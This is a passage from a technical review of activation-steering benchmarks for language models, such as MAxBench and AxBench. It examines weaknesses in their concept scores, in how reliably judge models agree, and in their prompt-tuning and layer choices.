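Exclusivity and completeness measure something different from RAVEL's Iso and Cause scores, though they sound similar. Cause counts only the source entity's value as a success, whereas a sampled point has no expected value, so any animal counts. A subspace could therefore do well on MAxBench even if its coordinates had no stable relation to particular animals. One could test for this relation by blending the same point into several prompts and checking whether the same animal appears each time.

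Unlike Iso, MAxBench also has no questions about other attributes. An answer that mentions only animals could still have changed in mood, tense or factual accuracy. In the steering experiments on generated sentences, edits to one concept usually affected others.

For the concept score, the judge is instructed only to decide whether the concept appears, so a sentence about a dog in a car gets full marks for animals even though it also mentions a vehicle. Some of the accepted words are also very general. "Road" and "traffic" count as vehicles, "garden" counts as a plant, and "national" counts as a country, so an answer can get full marks for countries without naming one.

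The fluency and instruction-following scores reveal some side effects, but the judge ignores factual errors when assigning both. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models with a wider set of checks, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some recent steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's score, but any of them that expresses the concept more strongly than prompting also causes more side effects overall when the additional checks are included. These tests come closer to Iso, although they measure general abilities instead of specific attributes that the edit should leave alone.

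### Judges, tuning and a small test

Judge models often disagree about individual answers. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families, choosing among three verdicts, agreed in 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.393 (1 is perfect agreement). Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts to a similar extent. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports fairly strong agreement, about 0.70, between a judge model and a human, but with only one annotator and 50 answers.

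A judge's random errors partly cancel out over many answers, so a ranking of methods can be more reliable than a single judgment. In the first of these studies, a proposed correction to steering improved three of the four methods under both judges. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a judge accepts "national" as a country, every method that makes the text more political gains points. In MAxBench, the model that lists animals for the diversity score also has instructions to count the programming language Python as a snake.

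Appapogu and colleagues search for the best blending strength α on five prompts and test on five others. Separate test prompts prevent the most direct kind of overfitting, but five is a small sample of what people ask a model to write. The published standard deviations describe variation between data splits, so they don't show how much the scores would change with different prompts. A fair comparison requires the search because the best strength differs between methods, but the resulting score depends on both the shape and its tuning.

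They choose the number of dimensions that gives the highest reported score, which favours methods that can vary in size over single directions. The effect is probably small for the subspaces with an offset, because their scores hardly depend on size. They choose σ so that most sampled points have a length within the natural range, but a vector of natural length can still point in a direction that no prompt produces.

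Appapogu and colleagues also test each model at a single layer, which they chose partly because SAEs were available for it. Prompting doesn't depend on this choice, so a poor layer would widen its lead over the other methods. The large difference between Gemma 3 1B and the other models on random points could also come from the layer rather than the model's size.

As a control, Appapogu and colleagues apply the multi-dimensional methods to a list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "bread". These words share no concept, so the score should be low and rise as the subspace grows. This happens in Gemma 3 1B and Llama, but in Gemma 3 27B some of the real concepts score lower than the unrelated nouns. The methods may have failed to find those concepts, or the concepts may have a shape that none of the methods can represent. Either way, a moderate score on that model is weak evidence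 that a method has found a concept.
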